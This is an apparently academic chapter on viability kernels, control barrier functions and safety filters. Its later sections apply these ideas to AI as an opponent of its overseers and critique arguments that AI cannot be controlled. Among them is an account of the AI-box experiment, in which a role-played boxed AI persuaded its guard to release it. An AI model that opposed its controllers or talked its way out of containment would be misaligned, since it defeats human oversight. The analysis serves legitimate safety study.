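In round 1, the algorithm deletes only the lower rapids, because every other position has a next position in K. The middle rapids now lead only to a deleted position, so the algorithm deletes them in round 2, and it deletes the upper rapids in round 3. In round 4, the open river still has the side channel as a possible next position, so the algorithm stops. The viability kernel consists of the harbour, the open river and the side channel. The number of the round in which the algorithm deletes a position equals the longest exit time from that position, in steps.

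The result also gives the regulation map. The boat may stay in the harbour or leave it, but from the open river it must turn into the side channel. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) defines the viable set as the state-action pairs that lead into the kernel, and shows that a controller is safe exactly if it always chooses from this set. A learning controller does not need to know the whole set. If it already has a preferred action for each state, it only needs to recognize the safe action closest to that preference and rule out any unsafe actions that are at least as close.

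A small change can shrink the kernel greatly. If a fallen tree blocks the entrance to the side channel, the open river leads only to the upper rapids. The algorithm then deletes the open river in round 4 and the side channel in round 5, leaving only the harbour. If the harbour also closes and all boats have to leave, the algorithm deletes it in round 5 too. The kernel is then empty, and the boat will go over the waterfall within five steps from any position.

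Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre note that if there are finitely many states, the algorithm always stops after finitely many rounds. With infinitely many states, it may never stop. Suppose the controller of x' = x + u can change u only every 0.69 time units (more precisely, every ln 2). Between changes, x doubles and the input is added, so

next x = 2x + u

With u between −1 and 1 and K the interval from −2 to 2, round 1 leaves the states between −1.5 and 1.5, since from any larger x even u = −1 leads to a value above 2. Round 2 leaves those between −1.25 and 1.25, and round n those between −(1 + 2⁻ⁿ) and 1 + 2⁻ⁿ. These limits approach −1 and 1, the bounds of the viability kernel, but don't reach them in any finite number of rounds, so the set left after each round still contains states from which the system must eventually leave K.

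For systems that move continuously, Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre divide time into short steps and space into a grid. A step from one grid point rarely lands exactly on another, so they slightly enlarge the set of possible next states. The enlargement must be big enough to include a grid point and the velocities at nearby states, but small enough to vanish as the grid becomes finer. They prove that the computed sets then converge to the viability kernel. But for a finite step, the enlarged system allows transitions that the real one does not, so the computed set can include states from which safety cannot be kept. A safety margin must allow for this error, and the computation needed to refine the grid rises steeply with the number of state variables.

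### Some input, every input and every disturbance

A set can be safe in three different senses, which differ in who or what chooses the velocity:

- In a viable set, some input keeps the system inside. At each boundary state, at least one input must give a tangent velocity.
- In a set that is invariant under every input, nothing the controller does can take the system out. Every input must give a tangent velocity.
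- In a robustly viable set, the controller can keep the system inside whatever the permitted disturbances do. At least one input must give a velocity that is tangent for every permitted disturbance.

For example, if x' = −x + u with u between −1 and 1, the range from −1 to 1 is invariant under every input, because at x = 1 even u = 1 cannot raise x any further. If x' = x + u, the same range is viable but not invariant, because u = 1 drives x out from any starting point above −1.

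Krivan (1991) considers viability the more suitable concept for control, since a controller needs only one input that works. Aubin (1987), in *Viability Tubes and the Target Problem*, studies both when at least one trajectory leads from a starting set to a target and when every trajectory does. Which version is appropriate depends on what F represents in the inclusion x' ∈ F(x). One tangent velocity is enough if F lists velocities from which a controller can choose, but all of them have to be tangent if F lists velocities that might occur through chance or error.

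Most real systems involve both kinds. Suppose

x' = x + u + d

where the input u is between −1 and 1, the disturbance d is between −δ and δ, and K runs from −2 to 2. At the upper boundary b of a robustly viable range, the worst disturbance is δ and the best input is −1. The velocity is then b − 1 + δ, which must not be positive, so b can be at most 1 − δ. The same calculation applies at the lower boundary. For δ below 1, the robust kernel is therefore

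[−(1 − δ), 1 − δ]

With disturbances of at most δ = 0.4, safety can be kept from any state between −0.6 and 0.6. With δ = 0.9, that range shrinks to between −0.1 and 0.1. If x starts at 0.7 and δ = 0.4, a constant disturbance of 0.4 drives x past 2 after 2.6 time units, even under the best possible control.

For δ above 1, the robust kernel is empty. If δ = 1.2 and the system starts at 0, a disturbance of 1.2 exceeds the strongest opposing input by 0.2. The state x then rises, faster as it grows, and passes 2 after about 2.4 time units. At δ = 1, only x = 0 could remain in the kernel, and only if the controller can see each disturbance in time to cancel it.

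A designer thus needs to know the range of disturbances to find the robust kernel. A designer who assumes δ = 0.8 will consider the states between −0.2 and 0.2 safe, but if δ is really 1.1, none of them is. Livesay (2025), in *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones*, points out that a model can only approximate a real system, so it's often crucial to know how much modelling error the system can withstand. Krivan allows for errors in both the system's equations and K, since people often don't know either exactly.

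The braking car needs a margin for the same reason. If the road may be wet and the driver can count on a deceleration of only 3 metres per second squared instead of 5, the safe distance at 20 metres per second rises from 40 metres to 67. A car at that speed with 50 metres to stop is in the viability kernel for a dry road but not in the robust kernel.

### Reachability games

Control under disturbances can be treated as a reachability game in which the controller tries to keep the state in K and an opponent chooses disturbances to drive it out. The robust kernel is the set of states from which the controller can succeed whatever the opponent does. The real disturbance may be something non-adversarial, such as weather, but a controller that can handle the opponent's choices can also handle any weather in the same range.

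The deletion algorithm needs only one change to solve games with finitely many states. It now deletes a state if, for every input, some disturbance leads out of the remaining set. Suppose a gust of wind can blow the boat from the side channel into the upper rapids. The algorithm still deletes the rapids in rounds 1 to 3. It deletes the side channel in round 4, because the boat cannot escape if a gust blows it into the rapids. It deletes the open river in round 5, so the kernel contains only the harbour, compared with three positions without the wind.

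For continuous systems, engineers often use Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which calculates the smallest margin to the edge of K that will occur if the controller and the disturbance both act optimally. The robust kernel consists of the states for which this margin is not negative. For x' = x + u + d with δ = 0.4, the margin at x = 0.5 is 1.5, because the controller can prevent x from rising. At x = 0.7 it is negative. Massiani and colleagues describe the method as an optimal control problem formulated independently of the system's task. Its solution also provides a backup controller that can take over when safety is at risk.

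The order of moves can decide the game even when both sides keep the same choices. Suppose x' = ud, where the controller chooses u and the opponent chooses d, each can be only 1 or −1, and K is the interval from −1 to 1. If the controller sees d before choosing u, it can make x fall at the upper boundary and rise at the lower one, so x stays in K forever. If the opponent sees u first, it can always set d equal to u, so x' is always 1 and x leaves K after at most two time units.

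### An AI as controller, controlled system or opponent

Applying these ideas to AI requires deciding which part of the model represents the AI. An AI that runs a power grid is a controller, and K might be the set of states in which no line is overloaded. The viability kernel then contains the states from which the right inputs would prevent an overload. To show that the AI will choose those inputs, one must also check that its choices always belong to the regulation map.

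If people are the controllers and the AI is the system they control, the AI's behavior is part of f. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) applies viability theory to AI agents in roughly this way, using a supervising program that can only tighten an agent's limits or stop it. The size of the kernel depends on how strong the available inputs are and how fast the AI moves away from acceptable behavior by itself. In x' = cx + u with u between −1 and 1, inputs can hold any state from −1/c to 1/c. If c is ten times larger and the inputs stay the same, this range is ten times narrower.

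An AI is an opponent if people want a guarantee that holds whatever it does. They then have to find inputs that work against every action open to the AI, including actions that it may have no tendency to take. The equation x' = x + u + d shows how much this matters. Suppose people choose u between −1 and 1, the AI chooses d between −δ and δ, and K again runs from −2 to 2. The states from which the system can stay in K are:

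| Strength of the AI (δ) | AI helps people | AI does nothing | AI opposes people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −1.4 to 1.4 | −1 to 1 | −0.6 to 0.6 |
| 0.9 | −1.9 to 1.9 | −1 to 1 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| 1.2 | −2 to 2 | −1 to 1 | None |

A stronger AI enlarges the kernel if it helps and shrinks the kernel if it opposes. At δ = 1.2, the same equation and K give either complete safety or none, depending on whether the AI helps or opposes. An AI that can predict people's decisions may also have the advantage of moving second.

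Treating an AI as an opponent gives the strongest guarantee, but it can make a system look impossible to keep safe when the AI's actual errors are small or tend to cancel out. Treating it as a reliable controller is too optimistic, because one wrong input at the boundary of the viability kernel is enough to put the system in a state from which safety can no longer be guaranteed. Du and Chan's model of machines supervised by language models takes a middle position by treating the language model's mistakes as disturbances, so any guarantee depends on a bound on their size.

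## Control barrier functions

An engineer who needs only one safe region does not have to compute the whole viability kernel. The engineer proposes a function of the state whose sign changes at the region's boundary, then checks an inequality that limits how fast the function may change. If the inequality holds at every state in the region, no trajectory leaves it. This check does not require calculating any trajectories.

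### Barrier certificates for a fixed system

The simplest case is a system with no input left to choose. For such systems, Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, start from a set of initial states and a set of unsafe states. A barrier certificate is a differentiable function B of the state with three properties:

- B is zero or negative at every initial state.
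- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- B never increases along a trajectory, whatever the permitted disturbances do.

A trajectory starts with B at or below zero and could become unsafe only if B rose above zero, which the third property excludes.

Suppose the heater in the room is fixed at 3.2 and it is 5 degrees outdoors, so that x' = −0.2(x − 21). The room starts between 20 and 22 degrees, and temperatures below 18 or above 24 are unsafe. Then

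B = (x − 21)² − 6.25

is a certificate. It is at most −5.25 at the start and more than 2.75 in the unsafe range, and its rate of change is −0.4(x − 21)², which is never positive.

If the outdoor temperature can vary between 3 and 7 degrees, this argument fails. A room at 22 degrees warms up when it is 7 outdoors, so B increases, although the room is in no danger. Prajna and Jadbabaie therefore give a weaker version of the third property, in which B only has to be non-increasing where it equals zero, which in this example is at 18.5 and 23.5 degrees. At 23.5 the room cools even when it is 7 outdoors, and at 18.5 it warms even when it is 3 outdoors, so B still proves the room is safe.

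The weaker version needs an assumption that their theorem omits: the gradient of B must be nonzero wherever B is zero. For example, if x' = 1 and B = x³, the rate of change of B at x = 0 is zero, as required, yet the state moves from −1, where B is negative, to 1, where B is positive. The stricter version does not need this assumption. It is also easier to search for certificates automatically with the stricter version, because the average of two certificates is also a certificate.

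Prajna and Jadbabaie extend the method to systems that switch between modes, using one function per mode. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* covers random disturbances, for which a certificate gives an upper limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

### Choosing inputs with a control barrier function

A control barrier function also tells a controller which inputs are safe. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the safe set as all states with h(x) ≥ 0, where h is a differentiable function that is zero on the boundary and positive inside. The function h is a control barrier function if, at every state in the safe set, some permitted input gives

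h' ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the safe set, h is large and the controller may let it fall quickly. The permitted rate of fall shrinks towards zero near the boundary, and on the boundary h must not fall, which is Nagumo's condition.

The proof that this keeps the set invariant is short when α is linear, so that α(h) = γh for some positive number γ. Suppose a feedback always chooses an input that satisfies the inequality. The product e^(γt)h(t) changes at the rate

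e^(γt)(h' + γh)

which is never negative, because h' + γh ≥ 0. The product therefore never falls below its starting value h(0), and dividing by e^(γt) gives

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt)

If h(0) is positive, the right-hand side is positive at all times, so the trajectory never reaches the boundary. If the trajectory starts on the boundary, it stays in the set by Nagumo's theorem, provided the feedback is Lipschitz and the gradient of h is not zero on the boundary.

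Earlier definitions of control barrier functions required h' ≥ 0 throughout the safe set, so h could never decrease there. Ames and colleagues say this is stronger than necessary and note that Aubin's work on viability already contained the condition h' ≥ −h, the case γ = 1.

### Comparison with Lyapunov functions

Engineers have long used a similar method to prove that a system converges to a resting point. A Lyapunov function V is zero at that point, is positive everywhere else, and decreases along every trajectory. For a control Lyapunov function, some input can always make V decrease. V roughly measures how far the system is from the resting point, whereas h roughly measures how far it is from the boundary of the safe set.

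A Lyapunov function V can also prove safety, because a trajectory that starts where V is at most 1 never leaves that region. But the same is true for every smaller value of V, so the state is not allowed to move away from the resting point, even when it is far from danger. For example, take x' = x + u at x = 0.5. Making V = x² decrease requires an input below −0.5. Keeping x between −1 and 1 with the barrier function h = 1 − x² and α(h) = h allows any input up to 0.25, so x can increase.

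The drawback of this freedom is that a barrier function does not show that the system ever completes its task. Ames and colleagues relate the two kinds of function to the distinction in computer science between safety (bad things never happen) and liveness (good things eventually happen).

### Safety filters

A safety filter applies the barrier condition to a controller that someone has designed for another purpose. The controller proposes an input u₀, and the filter solves this problem at each moment:

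minimize (u − u₀)², subject to h' ≥ −α(h) and the limits on u

The filter passes u₀ on unchanged if it satisfies the conditions and otherwise replaces it with the nearest input that does. In many mechanical systems the input enters the equations linearly, so the barrier condition is linear in u. Minimizing a squared distance under linear conditions is a quadratic programme, a standard problem that small computers solve quickly. In the designs that Du and Chan survey, a language model's outputs pass through such filters before they reach the machine.

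Suppose again that x' = x + u with u between −1 and 1, h = 1 − x² and α(h) = h. The chain rule gives h' = −2x(x + u), so the condition is

−2x(x + u) ≥ −(1 − x²)

For positive x, this simplifies to

u ≤ (1 − 3x²)/(2x)

At x = 0.9 the right-hand side is −1.43/1.8, or about −0.794. If the controller proposes u = 0.5, the filter therefore outputs −0.794.

Without the filter, an input of 0.5 would take x past 1 after 0.07 time units and past 2 after 0.58. With the filter, if the controller keeps proposing 0.5, h decays as 0.19e^(−t), the fastest the condition permits. As a result, x rises to 0.964 after one time unit and 0.995 after three, but never reaches 1.

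The choice of α determines how early the filter intervenes. With α(h) = 10h, the upper limit on the input at x = 0.9 would be 0.156 instead of −0.794. The state could then approach the boundary faster, and the filter would have to correct it more sharply later. At x = 1 the limit is −1 for every α, because h is zero there.

*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) combines barrier and Lyapunov functions in a single quadratic programme. When the two conditions conflict, the survey by Ames and colleagues recommends relaxing the Lyapunov condition, with a penalty, and keeping the barrier condition intact. The system then stays safe but may not reach its target. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) finds that such controllers can create new resting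 points that attract the system. For example, a robot whose goal is behind a wide wall may drive up to the wall and stay there.

### A safe set that is too large

A designer could also take h = 4 − x², which is non-negative exactly on the region K from −2 to 2. With α(h) = h, the condition for positive x becomes

u ≤ (4 − 3x²)/(2x)

The two choices of h give these upper limits on the input:

| State x | Limit with h = 1 − x² | Limit with h = 4 − x² |
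|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.25 (no restriction) |
| 0.9 | −0.794 | 0.872 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | Outside the safe set | 0.168 |
| 1.5 | Outside the safe set | −0.917 |
| 2 | Outside the safe set | −2 (unavailable) |

At x = 1.1, the second filter permits any input up to about 0.168, but this state is outside the viability kernel, so it is already certain to leave K. If the controller keeps requesting 0.5, the filter reduces the input more and more, and x reaches 1.535 after about 0.53 time units. Beyond that point, no available input satisfies the condition. Even if the controller then switches to u = −1, x passes 2 after another 0.63 time units. If the controller had used u = −1 from the start, the state would have stayed in K about twice as long.

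A control barrier function must satisfy the inequality at every state in K, and h = 4 − x² does not. At x = 2 the inequality requires u ≤ −2, which the input constraint does not allow, and no choice of α changes this because α(0) = 0. A filter built on h may still appear to work for a long time, since some allowed input always satisfies the inequality near the middle of K.

### Input limits and backup manoeuvres

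One way to avoid an oversized set is to build h from a manoeuvre that the machine can perform. Ames and colleagues suggest choosing a backup manoeuvre, such as swerving or braking hard, and defining h as the smallest safety margin the machine would have if it began the manoeuvre now. Under certain smoothness conditions, this h is a control barrier function, and the manoeuvre always satisfies the barrier inequality.

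For the car at distance s from a wall and speed v, the natural margin is s and the backup manoeuvre is full braking with deceleration a. The smallest margin is then the spare distance that defines the car's viability kernel:

h = s − v²/(2a)

With a = 5 metres per second squared and α(h) = h, the filter requires a deceleration b of at least

5(1 − h/v)

At 20 metres per second and 50 metres from the wall, the spare distance is 10 metres and the driver must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared. At 60 metres or more, the driver need not brake. At 40 metres, the driver must brake at 5 metres per second squared, the most the brakes can deliver. The lane-keeping barrier in the survey by Ames and colleagues has the same form but uses the distance to the edge of the lane.

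Using the distance alone, h = s, does not work directly. Its rate of change is −v, which does not contain the braking input, so the inequality gives the filter nothing to choose. High-order barrier functions deal with this by applying the condition twice. For the car, define

w = s' + ps = ps − v

for some positive p. As long as w ≥ 0, s' ≥ −ps, so the argument with the exponential shows that s stays non-negative. The brakes do affect w, and requiring w' ≥ −pw keeps it non-negative. This gives

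b ≥ 2pv − p²s

The car must also start with w ≥ 0. With p = 0.2 per second, a car moving at 20 metres per second has to start at least 100 metres from the wall, where the filter requires a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared. The viability kernel requires only 40 metres. The high-order condition also doesn't account for the brakes' limits. Here it never requires a deceleration above 0.2v, so brakes that can deliver 5 are sufficient only up to 25 metres per second.

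### Model errors, measurements and sampling

The invariance proof applies only to the modeled dynamics, which a real machine may not follow. Suppose the designer assumes x' = x + u but the true dynamics are x' = 1.1x + u. At x = 1, the filter with h = 1 − x² applies its strongest input, −1, and x still rises at a rate of 0.1. A sensor that always reads 0.09 too low has a similar effect. At x = 1, the filter receives a reading of 0.91 and permits an input of −0.816, so the state leaves the safe set.

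A robust barrier function has to satisfy the inequality for every permitted disturbance. For x' = x + u + d with d between −0.4 and 0.4, the robust kernel runs from −0.6 to 0.6, so h = 0.36 − x² is a suitable choice. Allowing for the worst case, d = 0.4, lowers the filter's limit on u by 0.4. At x = 0.5 the filter permits inputs up to −0.79, compared with −0.39 without the disturbance. At x = 0.6 it requires exactly −1, which is still available.

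A designer can also leave room for errors by making the safe set smaller than the kernel. Ames and colleagues require that suitable inputs exist in a region around the safe set as well as inside it. Outside the set h is negative, so the condition h' ≥ −α(h) makes h rise, which moves the state back towards the set. With h = 1 − x², no input is strong enough to bring the state back from beyond x = 1. With h = 0.64 − x², the safe set runs from −0.8 to 0.8, and suitable inputs exist out to about 0.90. If a sudden push moves the state to 0.9, the filter brings it back towards 0.8.

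The same margin helps against persistent disturbances that the filter does not account for. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which the disturbed system stays in a somewhat larger set. In the example, a disturbance of at most 0.05 can push x as far as 0.852. The designer must ensure that this larger set still lies inside K and that the available inputs are strong enough throughout it.

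A digital controller holds each input constant until its next update, so the time between updates affects safety. If the filter with h = 1 − x² chooses −0.794 at x = 0.9 and holds it for one time unit, x reaches 1.08 and can no longer return to the safe set. In this example, updating at least every 0.4 time units keeps x safe. Updates must be most frequent at x = 1/3, where the filter still allows u = 1.

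If updates are less frequent, the designer can use the discrete-time condition

h(next x) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x)

with γ above 0 and at most 1. Each step then leaves at least a fraction 1 − γ of h, so after n steps h is at least (1 − γ)ⁿ times its initial value, which is never negative. For updates every 0.69 time units, next x = 2x + u. With h = 1 − x² and γ = 0.5, the condition at x = 0.9 is

1 − (1.8 + u)² ≥ 0.095

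and it permits inputs up to about −0.849. This condition is no longer linear in u, so the filter may need a harder optimization than a quadratic programme. It also constrains the state only at the updates. Here that is enough, because x moves in one direction while u is constant, but other systems may leave the safe set and return between two updates.

### A test on a Segway

Ames and colleagues report an experiment with a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that falls over unless its motors keep it balanced. They rebuilt a commercial model with their own electronics and wanted its upright part to stay within 15 degrees of vertical, with motor voltages between −15 and 15 volts. They also limited its forward speed to 5 metres per second and its rate of tilt to one full turn per second.

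A barrier based only on the angle would have ignored the other limits. The researchers therefore used Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to compute a safe set on a three-dimensional grid with 75 points per dimension, or about 422,000 in total. They then fitted a polynomial to this set and used it as h. A small computer on the Segway solved the filter's optimization problem in 0.4 milliseconds on average.

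In the test, the controller received commands to swing the Segway beyond the 15-degree limit. The Segway exceeded the limit only without the filter. When the researchers kicked the vehicle, it stayed upright with the filter but fell over without it.

The experiment shows that a filter can run fast enough on cheap hardware to keep an unstable machine upright. The kick also tested a disturbance outside the controller's plan. But a polynomial fitted to grid points can deviate from the computed set, and a few successful runs cannot show that the inequality holds at every state. Applying the invariance theorem to the Segway would have required checking the fitted function itself and the accuracy of the model.

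### When a barrier function exists

If a designer cannot find a barrier function, the set may be unsafe, or the designer may have tried the wrong functions. Converse theorems give conditions under which a safe system must have a barrier function.

Ames and colleagues show that if some feedback keeps a closed and bounded set invariant, every differentiable h that defines the set and has a non-zero gradient on its boundary is a control barrier function. Under that feedback, h cannot fall on the boundary, and because the set is bounded, its rate of fall is bounded elsewhere, so some α is steep enough to permit whatever the feedback does. The trouble with h = 4 − x² is therefore the set from −2 to 2, and another formula for the same set would not help.

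On unbounded sets the formula can matter. Mestres and Cortés (2024), in *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, give the example

x' = xy + 1
y' = −y + u

with the safe set x ≥ 0. At x = 0 the state moves inwards at a rate of 1, so the set is invariant under every input. Yet h = x is not a control barrier function. At x = 1, its rate of change is y + 1, which has no lower limit because y can be any negative number, whereas α(1) is a single fixed number. The function h = xe^y defines the same set and does work. With u = 0 it grows at the rate e^y, which is always positive.

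Mestres and Cortés prove that a control barrier function exists in several broad cases, for example when the system, a safe feedback and a function defining the safe set are all polynomials. They describe finding the most general conditions as an open problem. They also show that every safe set of the kind they study has a barrier function if α may depend on the state more flexibly than the usual definition allows.

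A barrier function may also exist when no continuous feedback satisfies its condition. In another of their examples, the safe set is a disc, and safe inputs exist at every point, but they form two separate groups. The group around u = −1 is available for x up to 2, and the group around u = 1 is available from x = 1. A controller that acts along the whole edge of the disc must jump from one group to the other. This can happen only because the input enters the equations nonlinearly.

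The easiest case for barrier certificates is a system with finitely many states. Let B be 0 at every state reachable from the initial states and 1 at every other state. No transition leads from a reachable state to an unreachable one, so B never increases. If no unsafe state is reachable, B is a certificate.

Prajna and Rantzer (2005), in *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates*, prove a counterpart for continuous systems on closed and bounded sets. They assume that some function strictly decreases along all trajectories in the region. This excludes equilibria and periodic orbits, because a strictly decreasing function cannot take the same value twice along a trajectory. Some equilibria can be handled by removing a small region around them.

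*On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions* (2022) shows that, without such assumptions, a safe system may have no barrier function of the usual kind. It introduces barrier functions that also depend on time. Mestres and Cortés note that these exist exactly when a system is safe, but they need not be differentiable, and constructing them requires the set of reachable states.

The results are more favourable for robustly safe systems, which remain safe when their equations change slightly. Not every safe system is robustly safe. Under x' = x, for example, the state never leaves the set x ≥ 0, but any constant downward force, however small, pushes a state at x = 0 out of the set. Liu (2022), in *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions*, proves under mild technical assumptions that every robustly safe system has a robust barrier function that is also a Lyapunov function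 for convergence to a set. *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* (2017) shows that the states a robustly safe system can reach within a certain finite time always provide a certificate.

Knowing that a certificate exists may therefore help little in practice, since this construction requires knowing the reachable states, which barrier methods are meant to make unnecessary. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* that constructing barrier functions is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for all systems.

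## Impossibility claims that ask for more than safety

An impossibility proof rules out one particular property, so it matters for safety only if safety needs that property. Several arguments that AI cannot be controlled rule out something stronger than safety, such as steering an AI into every state or having it obey every order. Other arguments, from cybernetics and information theory, limit safety too, but much less tightly than they limit exact control.

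### Reaching every state

*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022), the journal version of Yampolskiy's 2020 paper, defines controllability as the ability to move a system around its "entire configuration space" with a control signal, and bases its argument from uncontrollable states on that definition. Yampolskiy considers control theory directly applicable to superintelligent systems because engineers can redesign any controlled system to have a separate regulator.

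The mathematics is sound, but it rules out full controllability, which a system does not need in order to stay in K. Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey uses a definition closer to safety, in which system A controls system B if A can influence B to achieve A's desired subset of states. They distinguish control over outputs from control over every internal state, and add that people who want control usually care about outputs. By this definition, an internal state that nobody can produce matters only if it affects whether the outcome lies in the desired subset.

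Yampolskiy also cites unobservability, meaning that some internal states cannot be inferred from a system's outputs. Safety does not always require full observability either. Suppose the two heated rooms on one valve have a sensor that shows only their average temperature. The operator can't tell how much the rooms' temperatures differ, but holding the average constant is enough to keep both in K. With two self-heating reactors, the same sensor would not show the growing temperature difference that causes the failure.

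In Yampolskiy's defence, the designers of the microwave oven chose its unreachable state, but people may not get to choose which parts of an AI lie beyond their control. He doubts that the people who build the first general AI will have safety in mind. He writes that a leading machine-learning conference may attract more than 10,000 people and its safety workshop up to 100, which suggests that about 1 per cent of researchers are safety-minded. He puts the chance that these researchers build the first general AI at no more than 9 per cent, even if they are ten times as productive as the others.

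He makes this estimate when discussing limits on testing arbitrary programs, but it matters here too. Workshop attendance is weak evidence, because attendees are not a random sample of the people who will build such a system. The concern does not depend on the number, since nothing guarantees that the uncontrollable part of a carelessly designed system will be harmless.

### Obeying every order

Yampolskiy distinguishes four types of control and illustrates them with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car takes the order literally, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it uses common sense and stops somewhere safe. Under aligned control, it also infers why the passenger wants to stop, perhaps to use a toilet. Under delegated control, the car decides for itself what is best for the passenger in the long term.

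Yampolskiy's best-known proof concerns explicit control. If someone gives an AI the order "Disobey!", the AI violates an order whether it obeys or disobeys. Yampolskiy compares this with the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and with Gödel's proof that some mathematical statements are unprovable. He contrasts this order, which the AI breaks by following it, with an order to draw a four-sided triangle, which is merely impossible to carry out.

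The proof shows that no system can obey every possible order. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that it covers only explicit control and would apply equally to any sufficiently complex agent, including a human. It would even apply to people's control over themselves. Their table of impossibility results lists the uncontrollability of AI as proved "under degenerate conditions".

A self-driving car can't obey the order "Disobey!", but it can stay in its lane, pull over or ask what the passenger means, all without hurting anyone. To turn the paradox into an argument against safety, Yampolskiy would have to show that for some order, every response takes the system out of the safe set K.

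The paradox does identify a real problem, because ordinary orders can also conflict. Suppose a hospital tells a robot never to leave a certain patient alone and always to leave the building when the fire alarm sounds. If the alarm sounds while the patient is in bed and the robot can't carry people, it has to break one rule. Its designers therefore need to decide which rule takes priority, and they can't use perfect obedience as their standard of safety.

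Yampolskiy argues separately against the other three types of control, based on a conflict he sees between safety and human control. Brcic and Yampolskiy are more cautious and call for further research on whether these types are possible.

von Wendt and Ellen summarized the paper for the online forum LessWrong, where one reader objected that its proofs depend on unusual meanings of words. Linda Linsefors gave a more favourable assessment of the original paper. She thought that the summary highlighted some of its weakest parts and undersold its survey of impossibility results from other fields. Some of those results do apply to safety, as the law of requisite variety shows.

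### Perfect prediction and perfect control

In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider argues that complete control is unattainable, defining it as full predictability of an AI's actions together with total adherence to safety requirements. Only adherence concerns safety, and a proof that predictability and adherence cannot both be achieved would not show that adherence alone is impossible.

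A strong chess program often makes moves that its programmers did not predict. The programmers can still be certain that every move on the board will be legal if the software that runs the game rejects illegal moves. A barrier function gives the same kind of assurance about a trajectory.

Brcic and Yampolskiy make a similar point about proofs that a superhuman AI is unpredictable. These proofs rule out precise and consistent predictions but leave room for imperfect ones that are good enough, and Brcic and Yampolskiy ask how much predictability would be sufficient. In Haider's defence, people may need some predictions to find out whether the safety requirements hold. If an AI can act in ways the designer's model leaves out, a proof based on that model does not cover those actions.

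A theorem in the survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy also concerns perfect control. Suppose someone accidentally copies a self-interested AI, and both copies want the same scarce resource for themselves. Brcic and Yampolskiy argue that neither copy can perfectly control the other. But they accept that one may control the other in some circumstances, so their result does not rule out a workable division of the resource.

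### Controlling an AI arbitrarily

Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, defines the control problem as how humans could control an AI "arbitrarily", and not just in ways that benefit them. This is more than safety requires. But his argument, which has ten steps in the original, would also rule out safety by human intervention:

1. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human.
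2. If humans solved the control problem, at least one human could limit what a superintelligence can do.
3. Anyone who can limit what a superintelligence can do is at least as intelligent as it is.

If humans solved the control problem, some human would then be at least as intelligent as the superintelligence, which contradicts premise 1. Keeping a superintelligence in the safe set K also limits it, so replacing arbitrary control with this weaker goal does not answer the argument, and a reply has to challenge premise 3.

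Rudnick himself discusses a parasitic fungus that makes ants climb plants and bite into leaves, although the fungus is less intelligent than the ants. He therefore restricts the premise to superintelligences. He admits that nobody knows why superintelligences should differ from ants in this respect, but suggests that limits may stop working above some threshold of intelligence.

He supports the premise mainly with an analogy to chess. People cannot beat AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program, in a fair game, and he expects a contest over control to go the same way. He also cites a role-playing experiment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, played an AI locked in a box that could communicate only by text. The person guarding the box would receive 10 dollars for keeping the AI inside. Yudkowsky persuaded the guard to release him both times he played.

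The experiment is evidence that human guards are fallible. The chess analogy is weaker, because keeping a system safe is more like avoiding defeat than like winning. In noughts and crosses, a child who has learned the right replies never loses, even to a perfect opponent. The child keeps the game in a robust kernel, and a more intelligent opponent has no additional moves. Rudnick could answer that the real world allows far more moves, and that a superintelligence may find some that nobody has thought of. That is a serious practical objection to any list of permitted disturbances, but it is an empirical claim, whereas Rudnick argues that control is logically impossible.

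He considers two further objections. Humans might give an AI a goal that it keeps after becoming superintelligent, or a superintelligence might consent to being limited. He replies that neither would be "significant" control. A significant limit must result from human intervention, which excludes limits such as the speed of light, and it must last as long as the AI does. An AI could withdraw its consent at any time, and even a cosmic ray could change its goals by flipping a bit in its memory.

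Rudnick's second condition is reasonable because viability also requires safety to last. His first is unnecessary because a system that stays in K by itself is as safe as one that people hold there. In his reply, he also concludes that lasting control is impossible because nobody can be sure a goal will last. But if an AI could keep its original goal throughout its existence, lasting control is logically possible, however unlikely.

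### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The law of requisite variety, formulated by the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, sets a minimum for the number of different responses a regulator needs. Ashby was a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

Suppose 100 different disturbances can occur, and the regulator sees which one has occurred before choosing a response. Assume that under any one response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, each response can then deal with at most one disturbance, so the regulator needs at least 100 responses. If 20 outcomes are acceptable, each response can deal with up to 20 disturbances, and the minimum falls to 100/20 = 5. In general:

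number of responses ≥ number of disturbances / number of acceptable outcomes

| Disturbances | Acceptable outcomes | Minimum number of responses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 20 | 5 |
| 100 | 99 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 50,000 |

The heated room shows the difference between exact control and a safe set. At a constant heater setting u and outdoor temperature d, the room settles at d + 5u degrees. Suppose d can be any whole number from 0 to 20. To settle at exactly 21 degrees in every case, the heater needs 21 different settings, one for each outdoor temperature. To stay between 18 and 24 degrees, it needs only three:

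- 3.6 when it is 0 to 6 degrees outdoors
- 2.2 when it is 7 to 13 degrees
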